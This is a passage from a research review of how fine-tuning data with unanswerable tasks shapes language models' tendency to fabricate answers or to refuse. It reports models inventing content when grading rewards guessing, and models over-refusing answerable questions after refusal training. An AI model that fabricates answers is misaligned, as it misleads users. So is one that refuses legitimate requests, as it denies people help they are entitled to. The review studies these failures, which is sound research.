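The formula a/(a + b) does not depend on the size of the rest of the dataset, so 750 inventions give q = 0 whether the dataset has 10,000 tasks or a million. But this assumes that training reaches the minimum. Developers usually stop after a few passes through the data, and a rare kind of task has little influence on each update, so a small share of bad examples may matter less than the formula implies.

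Data without any unanswerable tasks can still train guessing, though, through facts that the student doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, quizzed a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on the factual claims in a set of human-written answers. It could not consistently recall about a fifth of them. They then trained three students on the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which claims the answers kept:

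| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals on 500 biography requests | Supported claims in the biographies written |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The pattern fits the formula. All three students were trained on the same refusals, but answers full of unknown claims increase *b* for unfamiliar subjects. Answers with 50% unknown claims also did about as much harm as answers with 100%, so the harm may not be proportional to the share. But 50% is far more than 7.5%, the experiment used a single small model, and the answers with no known claims contained somewhat fewer facts. Refusals also spread to other tasks. A student from the same project refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of the 30 were requests for creative writing.

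Students may instead learn only the form of an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later-stage training, describes fine-tuning as a way to pass on format, phrasing and the shape of a good answer. On this view, a student would not learn any claims about Belarus. But it could still learn to summarize a page it was never given, because whether a reply begins with a summary or with a request for the missing page is also a matter of form.

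The most serious objection is that models invent for other reasons too. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that next-word pretraining creates pressure towards false statements and that grading by accuracy then rewards guesses. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score nothing, guessing is better than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. Santosh Vempala proposes deducting points for errors in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. With a deduction of *c*, a guess that is right with probability *p* scores p − c(1 − p) on average, so guessing is better only if *p* is above c/(1 + c). If a task depends on a missing file, *p* is close to zero and even a small deduction would favor abstaining.

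Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point to common associations from pretraining that override the details of a prompt. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, because short distances are usually associated with walking. Similarly, a summary usually follows "summarize this article", whether or not the article is included. Hu and colleagues tested finished models, so their error rates cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

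One reader of Goldberg's post pointed out that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than the pretrained model did. This result is awkward for the theory but compatible with it, since good examples can outweigh bad ones. It also means that invented answers may partly preserve a habit from pretraining instead of creating a new one. Measuring their effect requires comparing models whose training data differs only in those answers.

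## Experiments that change the answers to unanswerable training tasks

Zhang and colleagues came close to the comparison that the theory calls for. After judging about 7.5% of their cleaned Alpaca tasks infeasible, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OpenLLaMA 3B and LLaMA-2-7B, on four versions of the data:

- Original: the data stayed as it was.
- Random: stock refusals replaced the answers to randomly chosen tasks.
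- Selected: stock refusals replaced the answers to the tasks judged infeasible, about 960 of them.
- Added: all the original answers stayed, and new infeasible tasks with stock refusals joined them.

They tested each student on 200 infeasible tasks from another team's collection and on 185 feasible tasks held back from Alpaca. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a keyword signaling abstention, apology or denial. To measure general quality, GPT-4o compared the students' answers to the feasible tasks with those of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, Meta's fine-tuned version of the model. The win rate is based on how often GPT-4o chose the student's answer.

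| Training data | 7B: infeasible refused | 7B: feasible refused | 7B: win rate | 3B: infeasible refused | 3B: feasible refused | 3B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0% | 7.0% | 0.551 | 10.5% | 5.9% | 0.357 |
| Random | 14.0% | 18.4% | 0.296 | 16.5% | 7.6% | 0.336 |
| Selected | 73.5% | 8.1% | 0.443 | 66.0% | 8.6% | 0.335 |
| Added | 17.5% | 6.5% | 0.432 | 25.5% | 6.9% | 0.370 |

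Changing the answers to 7.5% of the training tasks raised the 7B student's refusals from 26 to 147 of the 200 infeasible test tasks. This increase reflects more than general reluctance, because training on the random version, which had the same proportion of refusals, led the student to refuse only two more infeasible tasks than before but more than twice as many feasible ones.

This is good evidence that the answers to a small group of training tasks can control how a student treats new tasks of the same sort. It is weaker evidence that the invented answers had caused the problem, because the selected version replaced about 960 of them with refusals and no version only deleted them. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the two models before fine-tuning, so the students may already have learned to answer such tasks during pretraining.

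Selection raised over-refusal only slightly in the first test, from 7.0% to 8.1%, a difference of two tasks out of 185. The increase was larger in a second test on more than 700 feasible tasks from a curated dataset, where refusals rose from 8.5% to 12.9% for the 7B student and from 7.3% to 13.4% for the 3B student.

It is harder to explain why adding tasks cut the 7B student's win rate to 0.432. Extra refusals can't be the reason, because that student refused slightly fewer feasible tasks than the original student. The same change slightly raised the 3B student's win rate. With 185 test tasks and a single figure per condition, these differences may be partly due to chance.

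### Why the added refusals did so little

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding refusals does not undo the invented answers that remain in the data. The theory's formula, a/(a + b), is compatible with this, since refusals can only dilute the invented answers, but it fits the measured refusal rates poorly. Zhang and colleagues kept the proportion of changed answers "consistent" across methods, which suggests they added about 960 tasks, though they give no count. With 960 refusals and 960 invented answers, the formula predicts that the student would refuse half of the infeasible tasks, but it refused only 17.5%. That rate would fit about 200 added tasks, while the 3B student's 25.5% would fit about 330, so no single count explains both.

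Adding tasks produced only nine more refusals out of 200 from the 7B student, which could easily be chance. The 3B student's gain of 30 is too large to be easily explained by chance, so "adding barely works" is a fair summary only for the 7B student.

The added tasks may also have looked different from the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not say where the added tasks came from. If they came from the benchmark in the same paper, they were mostly short commands such as "Jump from an airplane", and a student could learn to refuse those while still summarizing links. Students do pick up narrow cues like this. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left that instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions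 fell to zero.

Deleting the 960 invented answers and then adding the new tasks would have distinguished between the two explanations. A jump to around 70% would mean that the invented answers had been cancelling out the refusals, while a result near 20% would mean that the new tasks were the wrong ones to learn from.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) indirectly supports the first explanation. It started from models that had learned false statements about capital cities and trained them further on data without those statements. In one Qwen model, answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the matching true statements suppressed these false answers. This suggests that training has to contradict a learned falsehood directly. However, the study concerns specific facts learned in an earlier round of training, while Alpaca's invented answers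 teach a general habit and are in the same dataset as the refusals.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found a similar plateau in search agents, which are models that look up information before answering. Supervised fine-tuning with added examples of refusals left their refusal rate at about 10 to 13%. Reinforcement learning could instead make agents refuse too often. A bonus of only 0.05 for refusing led one agent to refuse 99.9% of the time.

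Zhu and colleagues would also expect adding refusals to cause trouble, since similar tasks then have opposite labels. But in their experiments models began refusing answerable questions, whereas here they seem to have kept answering infeasible ones. Which effect occurs probably depends on how many examples of each kind are in the training data. Some developers use a far larger share of refusals than 7.5%. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), a model for answering banking questions from retrieved documents, has 17,795 training examples in which the documents are on topic but insufficient and the answer is "I don't know". These make up 22% of its training mixture.

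### What a keyword count can miss

A search for refusal words may count good replies to unanswerable tasks as failures, because the best reply to many of these tasks contains no apology. "Please paste the article" and "Here is how to change the tire yourself" are both honest and useful. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave models mathematics and code tasks with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They found no pure refusals among the replies to 50 such prompts for each combination of model and subject, although some replies did recognize that the task was invalid.

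Keywords can also occur in ordinary answers. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) used a list that included "can't" and found that it slightly overcounted refusals, partly because of text like the song title "Can't Hold Me Down". Similar false matches may explain why students with no refusal training still "refused" 6 or 7% of Alpaca's feasible tasks, though the original data also contains some real refusals.

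In the Zhang experiment, this scoring favors students that learned the ten stock phrases, nearly all of which contain an apology or a denial. It could therefore exaggerate the gap between the original and selected versions and make GPT-4o look worse than it was. By this count, GPT-4o refused 58.5% of the infeasible tasks, fewer than the selected 7B student, but some of its other replies may have explained how to do a task, such as dusting a bookshelf, without pretending to do it. The scoring less convincingly explains the gap between the selected and added versions, since both used the same stock phrases. Reading a few dozen replies from each student would have resolved most of these doubts.

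### Wrong answers that follow the training answers

Kang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, though with questions that have answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B several times, varying the answers to unfamiliar training questions, and tested each resulting model on new questions that ranged from familiar to very unfamiliar.

One set of questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter less than about a 70% chance (a negative log-probability above 0.36). In the first training set, the answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, this was true only for familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both students favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first student's predictions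 approached 25% for each letter and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C, which are the blind guesses the theory predicts.

For TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, a question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got more than 6 of 12 attempts wrong. As unfamiliarity rose, a student trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers, while one trained to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions said that more often instead. The control with randomly placed "I don't know" labels, mentioned earlier, serves the same purpose as the random version of Alpaca and gave a similar result.

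Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was always at least as good, and the students guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, guessing had a higher expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%, and those students increasingly abstained.

For longer texts, Kang and colleagues then trained a reward model to score the facts in each answer. Like a student, a reward model can learn the wrong behavior from unfamiliar training examples. If those examples have high scores, it will overrate facts that it cannot check. To avoid this, they trained a cautious reward model on samples from Llama 2 7B itself, because unfamiliar topics in that data mostly came with wrong facts and low scores. The share of true facts in short biographies was 47% after supervised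 fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, and 64% with the cautious one. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised student described a yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The student trained with the cautious reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

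These experiments support the theory's central claim better than the Alpaca experiment does, because they vary the answers to a known group of questions and show that the student's guesses change with those answers. Every answer in the first TriviaQA set was correct, but the student still learned to guess, as Schulman's argument predicts.

The link to unanswerable tasks is less direct, since a gap in knowledge is probably harder to recognize than a missing input. How well refusals generalize also seems to depend on what the refused questions have in common. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models on 1,000 questions they had answered correctly and 1,000 that had led them to hallucinate, the latter paired with refusals. It argues that refusals should generalize more easily when the hallucinations form a distinct cluster in the model's internal representations than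 when they are scattered. Tasks with missing inputs may share a clear enough cue for refusals to generalize, but neither study tested such tasks.

### Early experiments with false premises

The idea that a few examples can change this behavior predates most of these studies. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) introduced FalseQA, a set of 2,365 questions with false premises written by 20 people. Each question came with an explanation of the error and a minimally edited version with a true premise. The edited versions made it harder for a model to succeed by recognizing the style of a trick question.

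Hu and colleagues suspected that models already had the knowledge they needed. GPT-3, for example, stated that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but answered no when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs. Hu and colleagues write that all the models they tried passed such direct questions, but their table includes an exception. MACAW, the 11-billion-parameter question-answering model that they went on to train, answered that tigers do lay eggs.

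Before training, MACAW rejected 8.7% of the false premises. After training on 256 pairs of questions, it rejected 81.3%, but it also labeled 23.9% of ordinary science questions as tricky. Mixing ordinary questions back into the training data reduced this error rate to 1.8%, but also lowered the share of false premises rejected to 72.1%. With all 1,187 training pairs and the same mixing, MACAW rejected 85.6% of false premises and mislabeled 1.4% of ordinary questions. Its answers to ordinary questions still got worse, with their word-overlap score falling from 55.0 before training to 49.1.

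This result is mainly of historical interest. The students had to begin each reply with the label "tricky question" or "true question", which turns the problem into classification, and Hu and colleagues noted that the newly released ChatGPT already handled their questions well. But a later finding by Du and Hu fits the idea that models have knowledge they don't use. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the internal activations separated impossible from answerable mathematics and code tasks before the model began to answer. It ranked a random impossible task above a random answerable one about 94% of the time. If models can usually detect the fault, a few hundred examples might be enough to teach them to abstain when they do.

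Du and Hu also found that this direction has almost nothing in common with the one for refusing harmful requests. Itai and colleagues had found a shared component for other kinds of abstention. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but safety training may help less with impossible tasks than the earlier result suggested.

Recent models still sometimes reject true premises. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, report that when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. They built a tool to search for prompts that trigger such behavior. In Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, 85% of the prompts the tool returned led to an unwarranted contradiction. This figure measures how easily a targeted search finds failures and is a poor guide to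 how often they occur in everyday use. John Schulman, a co-author, had included demonstrations that challenge a premise in his 2023 remedy for fabrication. Training data with such demonstrations evidently also needs examples in which the premise is true.

### Rewriting answers claim by claim

A refusal discards the whole answer, even if the student knows most of it. Becker and colleagues tried to remove only the parts that the student does not know. They had GPT-5 mini split each answer in 3,468 human-written conversations into separate claims. For every claim that required knowledge, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions, and the pretrained student answered each one twice. The claim stayed if the answers to at least two questions supported it and the answers to at most two contradicted it. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the answer without the rejected claims or, in 302 cases where too little was left,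 replaced it with a refusal.

In one case, a user quoted lyrics and asked which song they came from. The original answer correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. The student model, Qwen 3 4B, named "Beautiful Day" by U2 in all ten attempts, so a refusal replaced the correct answer.

They compared the rewritten data with the original on three sets of questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. They report recall and precision, from which the share of answerable questions refused follows directly:

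| Unanswerable half of the test | Unanswerable refused: original data | Unanswerable refused: rewritten data | Answerable refused: original data | Answerable refused: rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 56.6% | 64.1% | 12% | 23% |
| Concepts with invented names | 43.9% | 66.3% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with an invented noun | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24% | 47% |

The students refused more requests of every kind. A 47% refusal rate on answerable questions seems worrying, though a four-billion-parameter model may not know many of the answers. The results on biography requests are more reassuring. The student trained on rewritten data refused to write about 252 of 500 people, and for 224 of those 252, fewer than 40% of the ordinary student's claims were true.

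Some refusals replaced answers in which the pipeline had found no unknown claims. In one training prompt, the user said that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. The rewriter replaced the correct answer with a refusal. Seven of the 302 refusals were of this kind, and 95 of the 302 replaced answers that contained code.

The study also sheds light on whether refusals or cleaner answers matter more. One of its comparison methods comes from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. It removes claims that the model is uncertain about but adds no refusals. Lining it up with several other students from the same project gives the following picture:

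| Claims the student did not know | Refusals in the training data | Refusals on 500 biography requests |
|---|---|---|
| Left in, about a fifth of factual claims | None added | 4 |
| Uncertain claims removed | None added | 3 |
| Left in, half of factual claims | 302 of 2,079 | 13 |
| Removed | 302 of 2,079 | 214 |
| Removed | 302 of 3,467 | 252 |
| Removed | 100 of 3,265 | 66 |

Training on cleaner answers alone produced almost no refusals, and training on refusals mixed with answers full of unknown claims produced very few. Training on both cleaner answers and refusals produced hundreds. The rows differ in other ways too, so this is not a proper factorial experiment, but the third and fourth rows are the controlled comparison described earlier. On two of the three question sets above, leaving half or more of the claims unknown also returned the refusal rate to about that of ordinary training.

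This is better evidence than Zhang and colleagues' own experiment for their reading that answers elsewhere in the data can cancel out refusals. But the answers that did so here were true facts the student did not know, not invented replies to impossible tasks.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on detailed human-written answers with and without the claims that the model was uncertain about. Even without refusals, removing these claims made the model's answers less helpful, though its statements became more accurate. As a compromise, they kept the answers intact and appended a list of the uncertain claims, to teach the model to flag its own doubts. Its answers stayed about as helpful and accurate as before. It learned to add flags, but they were hardly better than chance at picking out false claims, with a balanced accuracy of 50 to 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

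### Larger models and realistic mixtures

The student models in these experiments have at most 11 billion parameters, and most were trained on a few thousand examples of a narrow type. A larger model knows more, so fewer of the correct answers in its training data would teach it to guess. It may also be better at noticing that a file is missing. But extra knowledge does not help a model summarize a page that does not exist, and what a larger model makes up is likely to be more convincing.

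Commercial models also go through further training after supervised fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues tested public checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B after each stage. It refused 9 of 500 biography requests after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after preference training (in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers), and 229 after reinforcement learning. Later stages can evidently change the refusal rate far more than most of the edits to fine-tuning data described above. But Murray and colleagues traced several odd behaviors in the final version of Tülu 3 to patterns in its supervised data that had persisted through reinforcement learning.

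A larger data mixture does not solve the problem by itself. When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on the much larger Tülu 3 data, the model refused only one biography request, and 34.4% of the claims in its biographies were supported, slightly fewer than with the small dataset.

The tests also leave out the most typical fault in Alpaca, a request to summarize an article that the user forgot to include. They do cover infeasible commands, unknown facts and false premises. Since the Tülu 3 data is public, researchers could find requests with missing articles in it and train three otherwise identical student models: one with the existing answers, one without these tasks, and one with replies that ask for the missing article. Testing the models before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the original answers matter in a model that people use.

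## Experiments with filters that remove unanswerable tasks

Developers can delete unanswerable tasks instead of rewriting their answers, but the tasks are hard to find. A keyword filter can catch a request for a picture, but it can't catch a mathematics problem with contradictory conditions, because no particular word marks such a problem. Several projects therefore use a solvability filter, in which a language model judges whether each generated problem has a solution and the developers discard those it judges unsolvable. Most of the experiments concern mathematics, where a program can easily check a student model's final answers.

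### How a solvability filter works

*Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical filter, used in ScaleQuest, a project that produced a million math problems with solutions. The prompt tells the model to act as a professional math teacher and decide whether a problem is "valuable", meaning that the text is a math problem and its conditions are sufficient to solve it. The model may try to solve the problem first, and it must reason step by step and finish with "Yes" or "No".

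The filter should catch questions like this one from the project: An emergency room has 10 survivors, each of them a man, a woman or a child. There are 4 men and three times as many women as men. How many children are there? The 4 men and 12 women already add up to 16, so the number of children would have to be −6. The wording looks normal, so the fault appears only when somebody does the sum.

The filter model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, rejected 19.4% of 2 million generated questions, or about 390,000. The solvability and difficulty checks together cost about $143 in computing time. Ding and colleagues add that the teacher model gave a final answer to nearly all of the remaining questions, which they take as a sign that most were solvable. This is weak evidence, because teacher models often give confident answers to impossible tasks.

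Another method is to keep only questions for which repeated solutions agree. For the dataset described in *SAND-Math* (2025), a teacher solved each of 23,437 questions several times, and the developers kept the 17,578 for which every final answer was the same. This method would discard the earlier problem about the train and the car if the teacher assumed a different distance each time, but would keep it if the teacher always assumed the same one. It also discards sound problems that the teacher sometimes gets wrong.

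For tasks that need a tool, the filter can take the tool into account. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching documents. It keeps a question only if the answer Gemini 2.5 Pro writes from the right documents largely matches an answer based on what a simple search tool finds. The filter can therefore remove a question that has a good answer, because the model being trained would have no way to reach it.

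### Training the question writer

Ding and colleagues also tried to prevent faulty questions. They started with a model trained to solve problems and fine-tuned it to write them, using about 15,000 questions from two standard collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Many of its questions were still unsolvable or too easy. They took 10,000 of them and had another model rewrite each one, choosing at random whether to make it solvable or make it harder. The question writer then trained on pairs of an original question *o* and its rewrite *r*, to reduce

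−log σ(β [log p(r)/p₀(r) − log p(o)/p₀(o)]).

p is the probability the question writer assigns to a question, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the rewrites become more likely and the originals less likely.

The published examples of rewriting tasks to make them solvable are sensible. GPT-4o-mini repaired the emergency-room question by making the number of women equal to the number of men, which leaves two children. The task "Find the sum of the first three terms of this series" didn't include the series, so the rewrite added a first term and a common difference.

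Rewriting for difficulty is riskier. The prompt resembles the one in *WizardLM* and also allows 10 to 20 extra words. In one original question, the average of 15 numbers is 32 and rises to 34 when another number is added, so the new number must be 64. The harder version also asks for the standard deviation of all 16 numbers, which the two averages don't determine. A pair like this trains the question writer to favor an ill-posed problem over a sound one.

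The choice of rewriting model also matters, since rewriting with Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o judged solvable. Ding and colleagues still used the same model as their solvability filter. Judging a question may be easier than repairing it, but the filter should have been tested separately. Their experiments measured the effects of the two training stages and the method for choosing solutions, but not the effect of the filter.

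### Removing a risky type of rewriting

In *AceMath*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed problems by type instead of having a model judge each one. They had GPT-4o-mini write new problems with methods based on *WizardLM* and found that adding constraints sometimes made a problem unsolvable or too hard. They excluded all problems made by adding constraints, along with any longer than 300 words. This removed about 500,000 problems and left about a million.

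They tested the decision by putting the 500,000 back. The student was Qwen2.5-7B, and the scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Generated problems in the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.53 |
| Selected problems only | 64.19 |
| Selected problems plus the 500,000 rejected ones | 62.95 |

The rejected problems eliminated about three-quarters of the gain from the generated data. This is good evidence for careful selection, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unanswerable problems, because the rejected group also contained long problems and solvable problems that were too hard for the teacher. Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to incorrect answers, which could come from unanswerable or solvable problems.

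Stricter selection did not help further. A student trained only on the 800,000 problems for which two teachers gave matching answers scored 63.55, about the same as one trained on all 2.3 million problems (63.59). The best result came from mixing problems that had matching answers with unchecked ones.

### Six strategies, one student

*FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison that included the ScaleQuest filter. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 150,000 problems by suggesting edits that would add reasoning steps to existing problems, then making those edits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote three solutions to each problem and also acted as the solvability filter. Seegmiller and colleagues applied six quality-control strategies to these problems and solutions and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on each resulting dataset.

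| Problems kept | Solution used | Number kept | GSM8K | MATH | Average | Average with 45,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 150,000 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| All | One with the majority answer, or the first if there is no majority | 150,000 | 86.4 | 60.9 | 73.7 | 69.8 |
| At least two of three answers match | One with the majority answer | 90,000 | 84.5 | 59.4 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
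| Judged solvable | First | 70,000 | 84.1 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| Judged solvable | Highest score from a reward model | 70,000 | 84.5 | 57.9 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| All three answers match | Random | 45,000 | 82.9 | 56.4 | 69.7 | 69.7 |

The solvability filter lowered the student's average score from 73.0 to 71.2. The score fell by 2.9 points on MATH, the harder benchmark, and by 0.7 on GSM8K.

The best strategy removed no problems. It differed from the simple majority rule only in keeping 60,000 problems whose three answers all differed. Many of these problems are probably ill-posed, and many probably have wrong solutions, but keeping them raised the average from 72.0 to 73.7.

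Part of this advantage comes from size. Every student went through its dataset five times, so a larger dataset also meant more training. The last column of the table shows the results with each dataset cut to 45,000 problems, which removes this difference. All six averages then fall between 69.1 and 69.8, a range narrow enough to be due to chance, so the filtered data was no better than the same amount of unfiltered data.

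One explanation is that unsolvable problems barely reduce accuracy. Another is that the filter removed useful problems as well as harmful ones, and the two effects cancelled out.

### Sound problems that filters reject

Seegmiller and colleagues tested whether the filter was discarding good problems by applying it to MATH500, a set of 500 human-written problems with known answers. The filter should have accepted nearly all of them, but it rejected 151, or 30%. The rejection rate rose with difficulty, from 14% at the easiest of five levels to 31% at the fourth and 49% at the hardest. This would explain why filtering hurt the student model more on MATH than on GSM8K.

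The filter model solves 83.6% of the full MATH test set, from which MATH500 comes, but it accepted only 70% of the sample, so it must have rejected some problems it could solve. The word "valuable" in the prompt may be part of the reason, since a problem can be solvable without seeming valuable.

These errors make the rejection rate a poor estimate of how many generated problems were unsolvable. The filter rejected 80,000 of the 150,000 problems, or 53%. Suppose that it caught every unsolvable problem and also rejected a share *f* of the solvable ones. If *u* is the true share of unsolvable problems, then

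u + (1 − u)f = 0.53.

With *f* at 0.30, the average for MATH500, *u* is about 33%. It falls to about 8% with *f* at 0.49, the rate for the hardest problems. If the filter missed some unsolvable problems, the true share would be higher in both cases.

*Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (Ariyarathne, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes exercises for schoolchildren and uses Gemini to check whether they are solvable. One faulty exercise reads "I have 8 units. 2 of them are tens. What is this value?" In a manual check of 200 exercises, Gemini caught only 40% of the unsolvable ones and wrongly rejected 11.76% of the solvable ones. These percentages would fit a sample of about 170 solvable and 30 unsolvable exercises, which would mean that Gemini discarded 20 solvable exercises and 12 unsolvable ones.

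With the filter in place, the solvable share of the system's output rose from 81.92% to 84.17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ariyarathne and colleagues accept the loss of good exercises as a precaution. This is reasonable for a worksheet, because the system can write another exercise, but less so for training data if most of the discarded problems are hard ones.

Filtering with a stronger model may keep more hard problems in the data. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, aimed to remove problems that were too easy or that no attempt had solved. It used a stronger model for the second round of filtering because a weaker one was expected to discard many hard problems as unsolvable. *AM-Thinking-v1* sometimes kept the problem and replaced its reference answer, which it treated as potentially wrong if two other models agreed on a different answer.

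Another option is to split the judgment into smaller steps. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, have a model list the conditions and goals of a problem and then make five checks:

1. The text contains no stray instructions, such as "please rewrite", and does not give away the answer.
2. The language and mathematical notation are free of errors.
3. Each condition is possible by itself, which rules out a negative area.
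4. The conditions do not contradict each other.
5. The conditions are sufficient to reach the goal.

The emergency-room question should pass the first three checks and fail the fourth. Another ScaleQuest question is how many sides a regular polygon has, with no other information about the polygon. It should fail the fifth check.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 2,147 generated problems, 848 of which experts had marked as flawed. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 15 points higher than that of asking a model for a verdict. But 262 of the 848 flaws concerned stray instructions, language or notation. A problem with a spelling mistake may still be solvable, so checks for such flaws can also remove useful training data.

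The test set also gives weak evidence that larger judges raise many false alarms. To collect enough flawed problems, Shen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge 10,000 generated problems, then selected about 4,000, aiming for three judged incorrect for every one judged correct. Experts found only 39.5% of the final set flawed. If that set kept the three-to-one ratio, at least 47% of the problems the model had judged incorrect were sound. This figure is rough because the ratio may have changed when the researchers reduced the 4,000 problems to 2,147.

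### Training on invalid problems

*SPARQ* (2025) provides further evidence that faulty training data need not lower accuracy. Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues had Gemma-2-27b-it write variations on MATH training problems, each with an intended solution. A smaller student, Gemma-2-9B, then tried every problem 16 times. They kept the problems on which 10 to 90% of the attempts reached the intended answer and trained the student on its own successful attempts. Its accuracy on the MATH test rose from 38% to as much as 47%.

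They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve 1,000 of the generated problems and counted a problem as invalid if Gemini's answer differed from the intended one. Problems that were harder for the student were more likely to be invalid, but training on harder problems still produced better students. With about 33,000 examples, training on a set with an average success rate of 20% led to accuracy over 2.5 points higher than training on a set with an average of 80%. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be robust to a good deal of invalid reasoning.

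However, "invalid" here does not mean unanswerable, as both of their examples are solvable problems with wrong intended answers. One asks for a quadratic polynomial with real coefficients that has −2i as a root and 5 as its constant term. The intended answer is x² + 9, whose roots are 3i and −3i. A quadratic polynomial with the roots 2i and −2i has the form a(x² + 4), and a constant term of 5 requires a = 5/4, so the correct answer is (5/4)x² + 5. The study may therefore be more informative about wrong answers than about impossible questions.

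Havrilla and colleagues also discarded every problem on which the student never reached the intended answer, which was the vast majority of those generated. This probably removed many of the impossible problems before training. In the comparison of easy and hard sets, difficulty and invalidity increased together, so the benefit of harder problems could have hidden some harm from the invalid ones.

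Havrilla and colleagues suspect that invalid problems do more damage when a model uses them as templates for new ones. Versions of their method that repeatedly reused the hardest solved problems as starting points produced weaker student models than the version that always started from the original MATH problems. But the student's success rates were similar on variations written from valid and invalid problems, which doesn't support their explanation, though it doesn't rule it out.

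The loss from the 500,000 rejected problems in *AceMath* seems to conflict with the results from *FLAMES* and *SPARQ*, perhaps because the filters removed different kinds of problems and left different amounts of data. Liu and colleagues still had 1.6 million problems in their final training stage, so they could lose some good ones without much harm. The filter in *FLAMES* removed more than half of a much smaller dataset, including many hard problems that were probably sound.

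### What accuracy scores leave out

These training experiments score students on answerable problems. A student earns a point on MATH for a correct final answer, and no question tests whether it would invent a missing distance or a negative number of children, so two students with the same score could behave very differently when a condition is missing. The results therefore cannot show whether unanswerable training problems increase confabulation or whether filters reduce it.

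Seegmiller and colleagues used GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems, for other comparisons, but left out its "critical thinking" portion to make scoring easier. The problems in that portion lack a necessary condition, and the right response is to point this out. Testing the students from the six strategies on it would have been a suitable first measurement and taken little extra work.

The formula from the theory section, a/(a + b), suggests that filtering alone would have little effect on abstention. A perfect filter leaves the abstention rate undetermined. A filter that misses 60% of unsolvable problems, as Gemini did, leaves the best rate at zero, though having fewer invented answers in the data might still weaken the habit of inventing them in practice.

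Other cleaning steps can make the problem worse by removing abstentions. Ding and colleagues discarded responses without a phrase such as "The answer is" or a marked final answer, and Liu and colleagues kept only responses in a uniform format with a marked final answer. A reply saying that the number of children is impossible would probably fail both filters, while a confident "0" in the right format would pass. *WizardLM* had the same problem when it discarded short replies containing "sorry".

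In the closest available measurement, Becker and colleagues found that removing uncertain claims without adding refusals produced almost no abstention. They filtered claims rather than whole tasks, but the result is still a reason to keep some unanswerable problems and pair them with honest answers.

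## Experiments that add unanswerable text and mathematics tasks with honest answers

NVIDIA deliberately included unanswerable tasks, paired with rejections, in the supervised fine-tuning data for Nemotron-4 340B, a language model released in 2024. The model's technical report calls them "incapable tasks", meaning requests that need internet access or live information. NVIDIA gave a language model some human-written examples of these tasks, had it write many more, and told it to answer them with rejections.

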